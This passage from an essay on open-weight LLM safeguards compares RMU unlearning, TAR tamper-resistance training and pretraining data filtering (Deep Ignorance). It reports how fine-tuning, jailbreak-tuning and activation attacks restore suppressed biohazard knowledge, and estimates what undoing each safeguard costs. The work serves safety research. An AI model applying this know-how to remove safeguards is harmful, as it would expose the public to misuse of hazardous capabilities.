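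In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations. RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 34%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 57%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

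RMU did better than most of the other methods tested. The model treated with circuit breaking, a related method, recovered to 66%, and the ELM model returned fully to the original model's level. Only the model treated with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, stayed lower than RMU, at 36%, but its writing was often not fluent. RMU also lowered MMLU by five points in this test, a larger drop than its inventors had reported. None of the people who ran the comparison had worked on RMU, but some had developed other methods in it, and those methods failed as well.

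Training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and according to Casper and colleagues it can also restore suppressed abilities, so people could weaken a safeguard without meaning to. The evidence for RMU specifically is weaker. Che and colleagues did one fine-tuning run on ordinary Wikipedia text, and its pattern of results resembled that of the simpler prompt attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning was much more effective. Wikipedia text was also their retain set, so this was probably a mild test. Fine-tuning on harmless biology, which a medical company might well do, could have a larger effect.

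By 2026 few people disputed this weakness. Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, two of the people who published RMU, also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, which found that unlearning fails within dozens of steps. The review also reports that methods that last longer tend to seriously damage a model's knowledge and fluency, and that there may be fundamental limits on how deeply any training after pretraining can remove knowledge.

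### Why it suits an API better

Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that a company serves through an API, the interface by which customers send requests to a model they can't download. Suppression may be enough there, because a customer who can only write prompts can't retrain the layers that RMU changed. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again before putting the customised version into service. Deeb and Roger likewise point out that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, not removing it. Suppression can still fail behind an API, though, as they note that other researchers have extracted hazardous information from RMU models with hand-written prompts.

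An API also makes the loss of virology knowledge easier to accept, because the company can give ordinary customers the unlearned model and let vetted researchers use the original. With open weights, everyone gets the same file. A vaccine researcher who downloads an unlearned model loses the virology knowledge, while an attacker willing to fine-tune the model can recover most of it.

RMU still has some value for open models. Li and colleagues argue that it stops people from misusing a model exactly as released. That may be enough to stop someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune. But people already upload models whose refusals they have trained away, and if just one person undid the unlearning and uploaded the result, unskilled users could download the restored copy.

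### Newer methods and the record of use

Researchers have kept proposing improvements. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) added noise to RMU's training to make it more robust, but WMDP scores still rose again after some modifications to the model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces UUE, which outperformed RMU on WMDP while lowering MMLU scores slightly less. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes PINT, also tested on WMDP. The UUE and PINT results come from the methods' own developers. RMU could already lower WMDP scores, so a developer of open models would want to know how well the new methods withstand hostile fine-tuning by someone else.

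Outside testing lags behind new methods. The newest method that Che and colleagues compared, PB&J, dates from 2025, and tampering raised its WMDP-Bio score from 31% back up to 64%. PB&J's developers were anonymous at the time, so it's unclear how independent even that test was. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in models that act as agents. Some of these methods intervene while the model is running instead of changing its weights, so users of an open model could remove them as easily as a content filter.

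The models used in published tests are also much smaller than the largest current ones. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* and *Forget What Comes Next* both still test on Zephyr-7B, and the largest models in the original RMU experiments were Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, over 300 times as many as Zephyr. The published tests offer little guidance to a developer applying the method to a model of that size.

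The known open-weight models with unlearning are research models. Li and colleagues released theirs, and Che and colleagues released 64 more for others to study. For major developers, the best available evidence is a 2025 survey by Casper and colleagues, which found that none of the ten reported tamper-resistant training. The survey counts unlearning in that category, so the finding probably covers it too. For RMU, at least, developers already had reason enough to leave it out of an open release, because the paper that introduced it reported that its effects wouldn't last in one.

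## Training a model to resist tampering: TAR

RMU trains a model to stop showing hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't prepare the model for someone fine-tuning it afterwards. In August 2024, several of the same researchers published a method that does, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). TAR borrows from meta-learning, a family of techniques for shaping how a model responds to later training. Meta-learning is usually used to make a model learn new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to make a model learn one particular subject as slowly as possible.

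Tamirisa and colleagues defend against an attacker who can fine-tune the weights freely but has limited compute, such as enough for 500 steps. They exclude attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the model's pretraining compute, since those attackers could train a model without safeguards anyway. They also exclude attacks that use only prompts.

### How the training works

The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to withstand tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, which gives each token its own random vector and works on every layer, whereas RMU uses a single random vector at one layer. On its own, Random Mapping is about as fragile as RMU. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score to 61.6% on average. The step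 is still worth including, because without it the finished model scored 47.3% before any attack.

Then comes the tamper-resistance training, which has an inner loop and an outer loop. Each round of the outer loop goes like this:

1. The developer takes the current weights and fine-tunes them as an attacker would, for 64 steps. This simulated attack is the inner loop.
2. At intervals during the attack, the developer tests the model on hazardous text that the attack didn't use, and calculates which changes to the weights would make its predictions less informative.
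3. The developer throws away the attacked model, returns to the weights from before the attack, and applies those changes to them, together with changes that protect ordinary abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for each subject, drawing on six simulated attacks that varied in their data and in the size of each update. Written as an optimisation problem, they were looking for the weights $\theta$ that solve

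$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

where the retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell(\theta,x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{0}(x)\rVert_2^2\,\big]$$

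The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is what the weights become after one of them. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over attacks in the first formula and over passages of text in the second.
- $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the hazardous text held back from the attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model predicts that text badly.
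- $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set, which for biology was a mix of other text and instruction-following examples, and $x$ is a passage from it. $\ell(\theta,x)$ is the standard language-modelling loss, which is low when the model predicts the passage well.
- $h_{\theta}(x)$ stands for the model's activations on $x$, and $h_{0}(x)$ for those of the model as it stood after Random Mapping.
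- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each goal counts.

The first goal concerns the model after an attack, and the second concerns the model that people will download. A developer could meet the first by overwriting the weights with noise, so the model's usefulness depends on the second.

A lot also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. The natural idea is to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so a slightly more patient attacker would have got through. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

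$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = -H(p)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, meaning the model cannot predict the next token. Trained this way, the model stayed close to random guessing throughout the simulated attack.

### Why the simulated attacks are expensive

Ordinary fine-tuning updates the model once per batch of examples. With TAR, the developer runs a 64-step attack before each update, so 750 updates involve 48,000 attack steps. The RMU model that Tamirisa and colleagues trained for comparison took 250 steps in total.

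TAR would take far more compute without two shortcuts. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the end of an attack would mean tracing that change through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and assume that a change that helps at the end of the attack also helps at the start. To protect against attacks of every length up to 64 steps, they run one long attack and treat points along it as the ends of shorter ones. Running each length separately would take 2,080 steps per round.

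The training also needs a lot of memory because it keeps separate running statistics for the attack and the defence. The developers recommend eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for a model of only 8 billion parameters.

Shortening the simulated attacks is a poor way to save money because it makes the model less resistant to real ones. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried lengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, models trained against longer simulated attacks withstood real ones for longer. They describe lengthening the attacks as a way to trade compute for robustness.

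Even so, the total compute is small compared with pretraining. If each of the 64 examples in a batch has 256 tokens, the limit for one of the biology datasets, the simulated attacks process about 0.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining corpus has more than 32 trillion. A bigger model might need more rounds or longer attacks, but compute alone seems unlikely to stop a company of DeepSeek's size from using TAR.

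### The developers' own results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them unlike the attacks used in training. Each attack lasted 500 steps. In the table, general ability is the score on MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted one. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

| Subject and safeguard | General ability | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
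|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

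The attacks undid most of RMU's effect and little of TAR's. But TAR lowered general ability by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU.

A developer can keep more general ability, with some loss of tamper resistance, by lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, which was 4 in the biology result. With a value of 1, general ability fell by about five points rather than nearly 13, and the average WMDP-Bio score after attack was 39.9% rather than 35.2%. Many developers would probably prefer the lower value, though five points is still a large loss for a safeguard that most customers will never notice.

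Averages also make any defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several approaches and keep whichever works. TAR less reliably resisted parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular technique that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Only two of the 26 biology attacks used this technique, so they hardly affect the average.

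Tamirisa and colleagues also tried to make refusals durable, with weaker results. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 6.3 out of 10 on conversation, down from 8.1.

Most businesses care whether they can still adapt an open model. Early results were good in one unrelated field. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its WMDP-Bio score by only two. The results look worse closer to the restricted subject, because when TAR defeats an attack, the attacked model's general ability collapses too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider that the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that an innocent user whose data contains some restricted material could also end up with a poor model. A vaccine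 company fine-tuning on virology papers is an obvious example of such a user.

### A correction and two retests

On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced in their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that the retain set for the biology model had been contaminated, and they released a retrained model. The instruction-following data contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so the training had been preserving some of what it was supposed to suppress. This left the first model open to prompt-only attacks, a weakness they credit Qi and colleagues with finding. They no longer saw this weakness after cleaning the data and retraining with the same settings.

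Qi and colleagues also found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a fault in a software library that had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. Once they fixed the fault, the protection was consistent up to 500 steps and varied beyond that. The conference version, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025), claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" in its abstract. That is an improvement on methods that fail within dozens, but a developer can't promise much about a defence whose strength at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the attacker's data.

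Che and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025, that TAR damages a model's general ability. Of the eight unlearning methods they tested, only TAR resisted short fine-tuning attacks. Just one of nine such attacks raised its WMDP-Bio score by more than ten points. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step could raise the score by more than 25 points. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.8 for the original model, and Che and colleagues considered its robustness "unremarkable" given how little else it could do. TAR came last on their overall measure, which rewards removing biology knowledge and penalises lost general ability.

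This retest may have understated what TAR can do. Che and colleagues included the corrected public model, but they trained most of their TAR models themselves, using 200 rounds of 16-step attacks where the developers had used 750 rounds of 64-step attacks. The shorter training may have produced weaker models. The retest also shows how much the outcome depends on settings that an outside team has to get right.

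### Attacks the training left out

TAR's main weakness is that an attacker can choose a method the training left out, and better engineering might not fix this. Tamirisa and colleagues encountered the problem while building TAR. An early version was trained without any simulated attack that combined harmless and hazardous data in sequence, and under that kind of attack its WMDP-Bio score rose to 58.7%. After they added a 64-step version to the training, the score after the full 500-step attack was only 29.7%, and the average across all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can fix such gaps, and suggest that later work could easily fix the remaining ones. They also note that their model withstood attacks about eight times as long as any in its training.

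But they found this weakness because they were looking for it before release. They added some of their test attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions, so the final score partly reflects how well TAR handles attacks its developers already knew about. Someone who discovers a new kind of attack a year after release can use it on every copy in circulation, and the developer can fix only the next model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that people can eventually get around it.

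### TamperBench

Groups that proposed defences used to choose their own attacks and measures, so their results were almost impossible to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. For every pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth.

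TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, which grades answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. TamperBench therefore tests refusals and provides little direct evidence of whether TAR keeps biology knowledge suppressed, the use where TAR did best.

Every model failed, with the worst attack on each raising its harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, the type of fine-tuning that did the most damage overall, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply.

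Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, using weights that the defences' own developers had published. Two of them improved on the undefended model in some respect:

- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. Before any tampering, however, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from getting them wrong.
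- CRL, a defence that separates harmful from harmless activations, kept its general ability. It reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning but performed almost exactly like the undefended model against malicious attacks.

These were the published TAR weights, so a short training run by outsiders can't explain the loss of ability. Some of TAR's advantage may come from that loss, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing answers as well as to refusals.

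Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models for which they report the comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and attackers could still get average harmfulness of at least 0.70. TAR did slightly better than the other defences, but the differences matter less than the fact that none of the seven stopped the attacks.

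Some of these defences assume a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with either defence, whatever the settings. A tuned defence might therefore help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, even if it does little against someone trying to break the model.

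### Using TAR on a frontier-size model

A developer of much larger models would first have to find out whether TAR works on them, because all its results come from models with about 8 billion parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues name scaling as a limitation, and they had not tested their code across several machines, which a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need. In a preliminary TamperBench test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and no added defences were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

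The developer would also have to accept a less capable model, though it's hard to say how much less capable. If the model lost around ten points on tests of general knowledge, a company such as DeepSeek, which advertises gains in factual recall, would give up a good part of what it sells. Applying TAR less strongly would reduce both the loss and the protection. Customers in biology might also find the model harder to adapt.

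Testing would also take a lot of work. TamperBench's full procedure requires 360 tampering runs per model, and a developer would want to repeat it after each change to the defence. For the two larger models, Hossain and colleagues cut the search to 30 settings and one or two attacks.

In return, the developer could say that the safeguard withstands several hundred steps of the attacks it tried. That claim may help the developer legally. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that existing tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that they could be liable if malicious people can easily adapt their models to cause it. But the safeguard gives little practical protection, because several hundred steps cost an attacker very little. A developer could care a great deal about misuse and still decide that this protection doesn't justify making the model noticeably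 worse.

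## Removing hazardous text before training: Deep Ignorance

RMU and TAR both work on a model that has already learned hazardous material, and enough further training tends to bring that material back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the text before training instead. The researchers, most of them at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models, or the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch that differed only in their data. This let them measure how filtering changes a model's knowledge and how well the resulting gap survives fine-tuning.

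### Building the filter

Training had two phases. The first used 500 billion tokens of English web pages, about 410 million documents. The second, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and exam-style questions. Running a good classifier over all of this would be slow, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened the text with a fast keyword search.

Deep Ignorance built its keyword blocklist by having Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from the WMDP biology forget set and extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The final list has only the 6,178 terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. Some are as ordinary as "bioinformatics". The search flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. These documents made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36%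 of the annealing documents.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a passage contains hazardous proxy knowledge. Its labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in other kinds of writing, so they had another model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They set a very cautious threshold, rejecting a document if any part of it has more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

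The "strong" filter removes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining, so both remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In annealing, the weak filter uses the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, which lowers the share removed to 4.96%.

Much of the removed text was harmless. On a test set that mixed papers with web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In another version, the classifier removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, and the share of pretraining documents removed fell to 0.94%. By that standard, nearly nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were probably fine to keep.

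### What the filtered models knew

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered text, a little of that text was repeated to reach the total.

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three large models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions and used the remaining 868 as a "robust" version. They also made a "cloze" version, which never shows the model the four options together and instead checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on either version. The last column of the table averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

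| Filtering | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze questions. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, so filtering didn't fully remove their ability to answer such questions. They may have learned some of the material from documents the filter missed, or worked out answers from general biology.

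Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average score rose under the weak filter, but almost all of the gain came from a reading test, where the score went from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing virology text is unlikely to improve reading, and elsewhere in the paper the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on the same test. Small differences in either direction could easily be due to chance.

There is less evidence on how filtering affects knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. They plot the scores but don't give the numbers, and they claim no apparent net loss only for abilities outside biology.

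A later experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), gives some idea of how much removing one subject harms a model's knowledge of a neighbouring one. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and measured loss, which is higher when a model finds the correct answer less probable. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. The increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, the subject they meant to remove. Their filter was much blunter than the one in Deep Ignorance, but a developer with biologists among its customers still has some reason for concern.

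The Deep Ignorance models were also fairly weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and its final score was 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scores 72.4%.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this unlearning method scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It turns them at right angles to their original direction, rather than pushing them towards a random vector, so that later layers can no longer use the information they carried. A second version also trains the model against simulated interference with its activations. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out because they considered it expensive and delicate.

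Before any tampering, filtering had no clear advantage. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on cloze questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Each attack lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered about 300 million tokens. EleutherAI's blog post on the experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed earlier methods by more than a factor of ten.

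The step count somewhat overstates the size of the test, because each batch held only 16 examples. Over 10,000 steps, the attack used 160,000 examples, counting repeats. The largest earlier tests that O'Brien and colleagues list used 64,000 examples, in 500 or 1,000 steps with bigger batches. Their own test was still the largest, but it used only 2.5 times as many examples, although it ran for 10 or 20 times as many steps.

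Filtering did best against harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text that contained nothing about biological threats, circuit breaking failed, but the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own field is therefore much less likely to undo the safeguard by accident.

Filtering was less effective when O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations directly. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, so it may have improved their test-taking more than their knowledge of biology.

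O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They rewrote the forget-set papers with wrong facts and mixed them into the annealing text. By one measure, the models relearned the material slightly more slowly, but on most tests the false papers made no difference or raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

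The people who built the filter ran all these tests. Five of the ten also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues that describes filtering as promising, so the review isn't independent confirmation. EleutherAI has published the models and invited others to attack them.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of forget-set papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

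This matters more as people connect models to search engines and let them collect their own sources. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. That reply is convincing when one paper contains the whole answer, as in their test, but less so for work that combines many papers, which a novice may find but not understand.

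Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the text comes from. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to filtered models, the models resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. They also became more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to changes in their activations. But no defence or combination the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

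The same weakness makes filtering less restrictive for legitimate users. A vaccine researcher can give a filtered model the relevant papers and get useful help. A model with circuit breaking would resist helping even with the papers, so a developer that combines the two methods gets better protection but loses some of this benefit.

### What filtering costs a developer

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the extra computing by dividing the operations used for filtering by those used for training:

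$$\text{extra cost} = \frac{F}{8.32\,P\,D}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations for filtering, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor 8.32 is the number of operations per parameter per token that Deep Ignorance measured on its own hardware. With $P = 6.86 \times 10^9$ and $D = 5.5 \times 10^{11}$, training took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Filtering with the classifier in both phases took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the training total.

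Filtering adds a smaller percentage to training compute as models get larger, because the classifier's compute depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model being trained. Training compute also depends on the number of parameters active for each token, which in many of the largest models is only part of the total. If the keyword search passes the same share of documents to the classifier, filtering would add about 0.18% to the training compute of a model with 32 billion active parameters.

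Even that estimate is too high for a large corpus. Only about 0.25 of the 0.83 percentage points came from running the classifier. The rest was one-off work, mainly generating labels and rewritten papers to train it, and wouldn't need repeating for a larger corpus. With a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's and 32 billion active parameters, filtering would add about 0.05% to training compute.

These figures measure operations, but developers pay for GPU time. The filtering run used 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. Keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs presumably sat idle for much of the run, and a company filtering trillions of tokens would have good reason to fix that. Even if it didn't, the figure would drop to about 4% for a model with 32 billion active parameters. DeepSeek accepted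 a larger slowdown than that in part of V4's training to get a better model.

The costs outside the computing bill are harder to estimate:

- **Mistakes found late.** Repeating a run because of a bad filter would take five days on 128 GPUs for a model as small as these. For a frontier model it could cost millions of dollars and delay the release.
- **Lost text.** Filtering out 8% of documents barely affected these models' test scores, which surprised EleutherAI. Standard tests could still miss damage that specialist customers would notice.
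- **Languages.** The corpus and the blocklist were in English, and an English keyword list would catch little of the hazardous material in the other languages of a corpus like Qwen3's.
- **Labels and staff.** O'Brien and colleagues could start from papers that experts had already sorted for WMDP. A developer who wanted to filter another subject might have to pay experts to do the sorting, as well as engineers to build and test the filter.

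A late mistake is a real risk because filtering seems sensitive to how developers implement it. Casper and colleagues cite an attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data that had little effect. But a company could catch at least the worst errors by testing a new filter on small models first. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained filtered models of many sizes and found that their abilities changed predictably with scale.

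Cost is a poor explanation for why the richest companies don't report this kind of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did all the pretraining for several models under a computing contract worth $476,000. A small laboratory might still struggle with the staff time and the risk of a failed run.

EleutherAI suggests that companies keep quiet about their training data to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. This could explain why some filtering goes unreported. These concerns don't give companies a reason to skip filtering, because they could filter without disclosing the method.

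### What it costs to undo

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. If that was the time for one attack, it used 34 GPU-hours and would cost $170 at $5 per GPU-hour, or roughly $200. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* assumes the 17 hours covered all four attacks, which makes each one about $50. The lower price fits better with the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining. At that speed, one attack should take a little under nine GPU-hours, and four should take about 17 hours on two GPUs.

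Neither figure was enough for a full recovery, as the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one when the attacks ended. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a short attack could almost certainly run a longer one, and that a few thousand more steps would cost very little.

A safeguard also gets cheaper to undo every year after the model comes out. Suppose a developer wants to keep the cost above a budget $B$ for $T$ years, while costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year. Undoing the safeguard today would have to cost

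$$C_0 = B\,r^{T}$$

For a $10,000 barrier that lasts three years, the answer depends heavily on $r$:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | Compared with $200 | Compared with $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 times | about $740,000 | 3,700 times as much | 15,000 times as much |
| 1.4 times | about $27,000 | 140 times as much | 550 times as much |

The 1.4 figure is based on hardware improvements alone. The 4.2 figure also includes better algorithms, which are assumed to cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for fine-tuning, because many algorithmic gains come from better designs and training data for new models, and an attacker can't apply most of them to a model that has already been released. A figure nearer $27,000 is therefore more reasonable for undoing the safeguard on a particular model, though better fine-tuning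 methods would raise it.

The faster rate is more relevant to an attacker who trains a new model from scratch. Nobody would pay more to repair a filtered model than to train an equivalent one, so the cost of training limits how much any safeguard can make an attacker spend. At $5 per GPU-hour, a Deep Ignorance model would cost about $78,000 to train today. If costs fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would cost about $1,100 in three years, and no safeguard on a model that small could then make an attacker spend $10,000.

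The calculation also leaves out data, which may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with papers that experts had already selected. They estimate that assembling a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. They expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to collect, though they don't know how good a dataset an attacker would need.

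The need for data is a weaker barrier when the data is public. Most protein sequences are public, so the protein study left the cost of finding them out of its estimates. One group could also collect a dataset and share it, so that other attackers would pay only for computing. EleutherAI describes filtering as resistant rather than robust, and hopes that this is enough against people who can't get much hazardous data. Filtering seems unlikely to stop a well-organised group.

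### Larger models

Today's leading open models are much bigger than the ones in Deep Ignorance, and fine-tuning a bigger model costs more per token. With the same number of tokens, the $50 to $200 attack would cost $230 to $930 at 32 billion active parameters. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8 flagship, whose name indicates 95 billion, it would cost roughly $700 to $2,800. All of these are well below $10,000, so larger models would provide the barrier only if the attack also needed more tokens.

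Three studies from 2026 trained filtered models at several sizes, but none retested the Deep Ignorance models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering was more effective in larger models. At the largest size, a model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute.

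The protein study found a similar trend in protein-sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt larger models more on viral tasks, because larger models learned much more about viruses when the data was unfiltered. It left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to repair. In the protein models, the computing needed for full recovery on the main test rose by a factor of 9 to 16 between 150 million and 650 million parameters, then by another factor of 3 to 6 by 3 billion, and the number of tokens also rose. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79, and the study concludes that filtering isn't durable against someone with modest computing and the right data.

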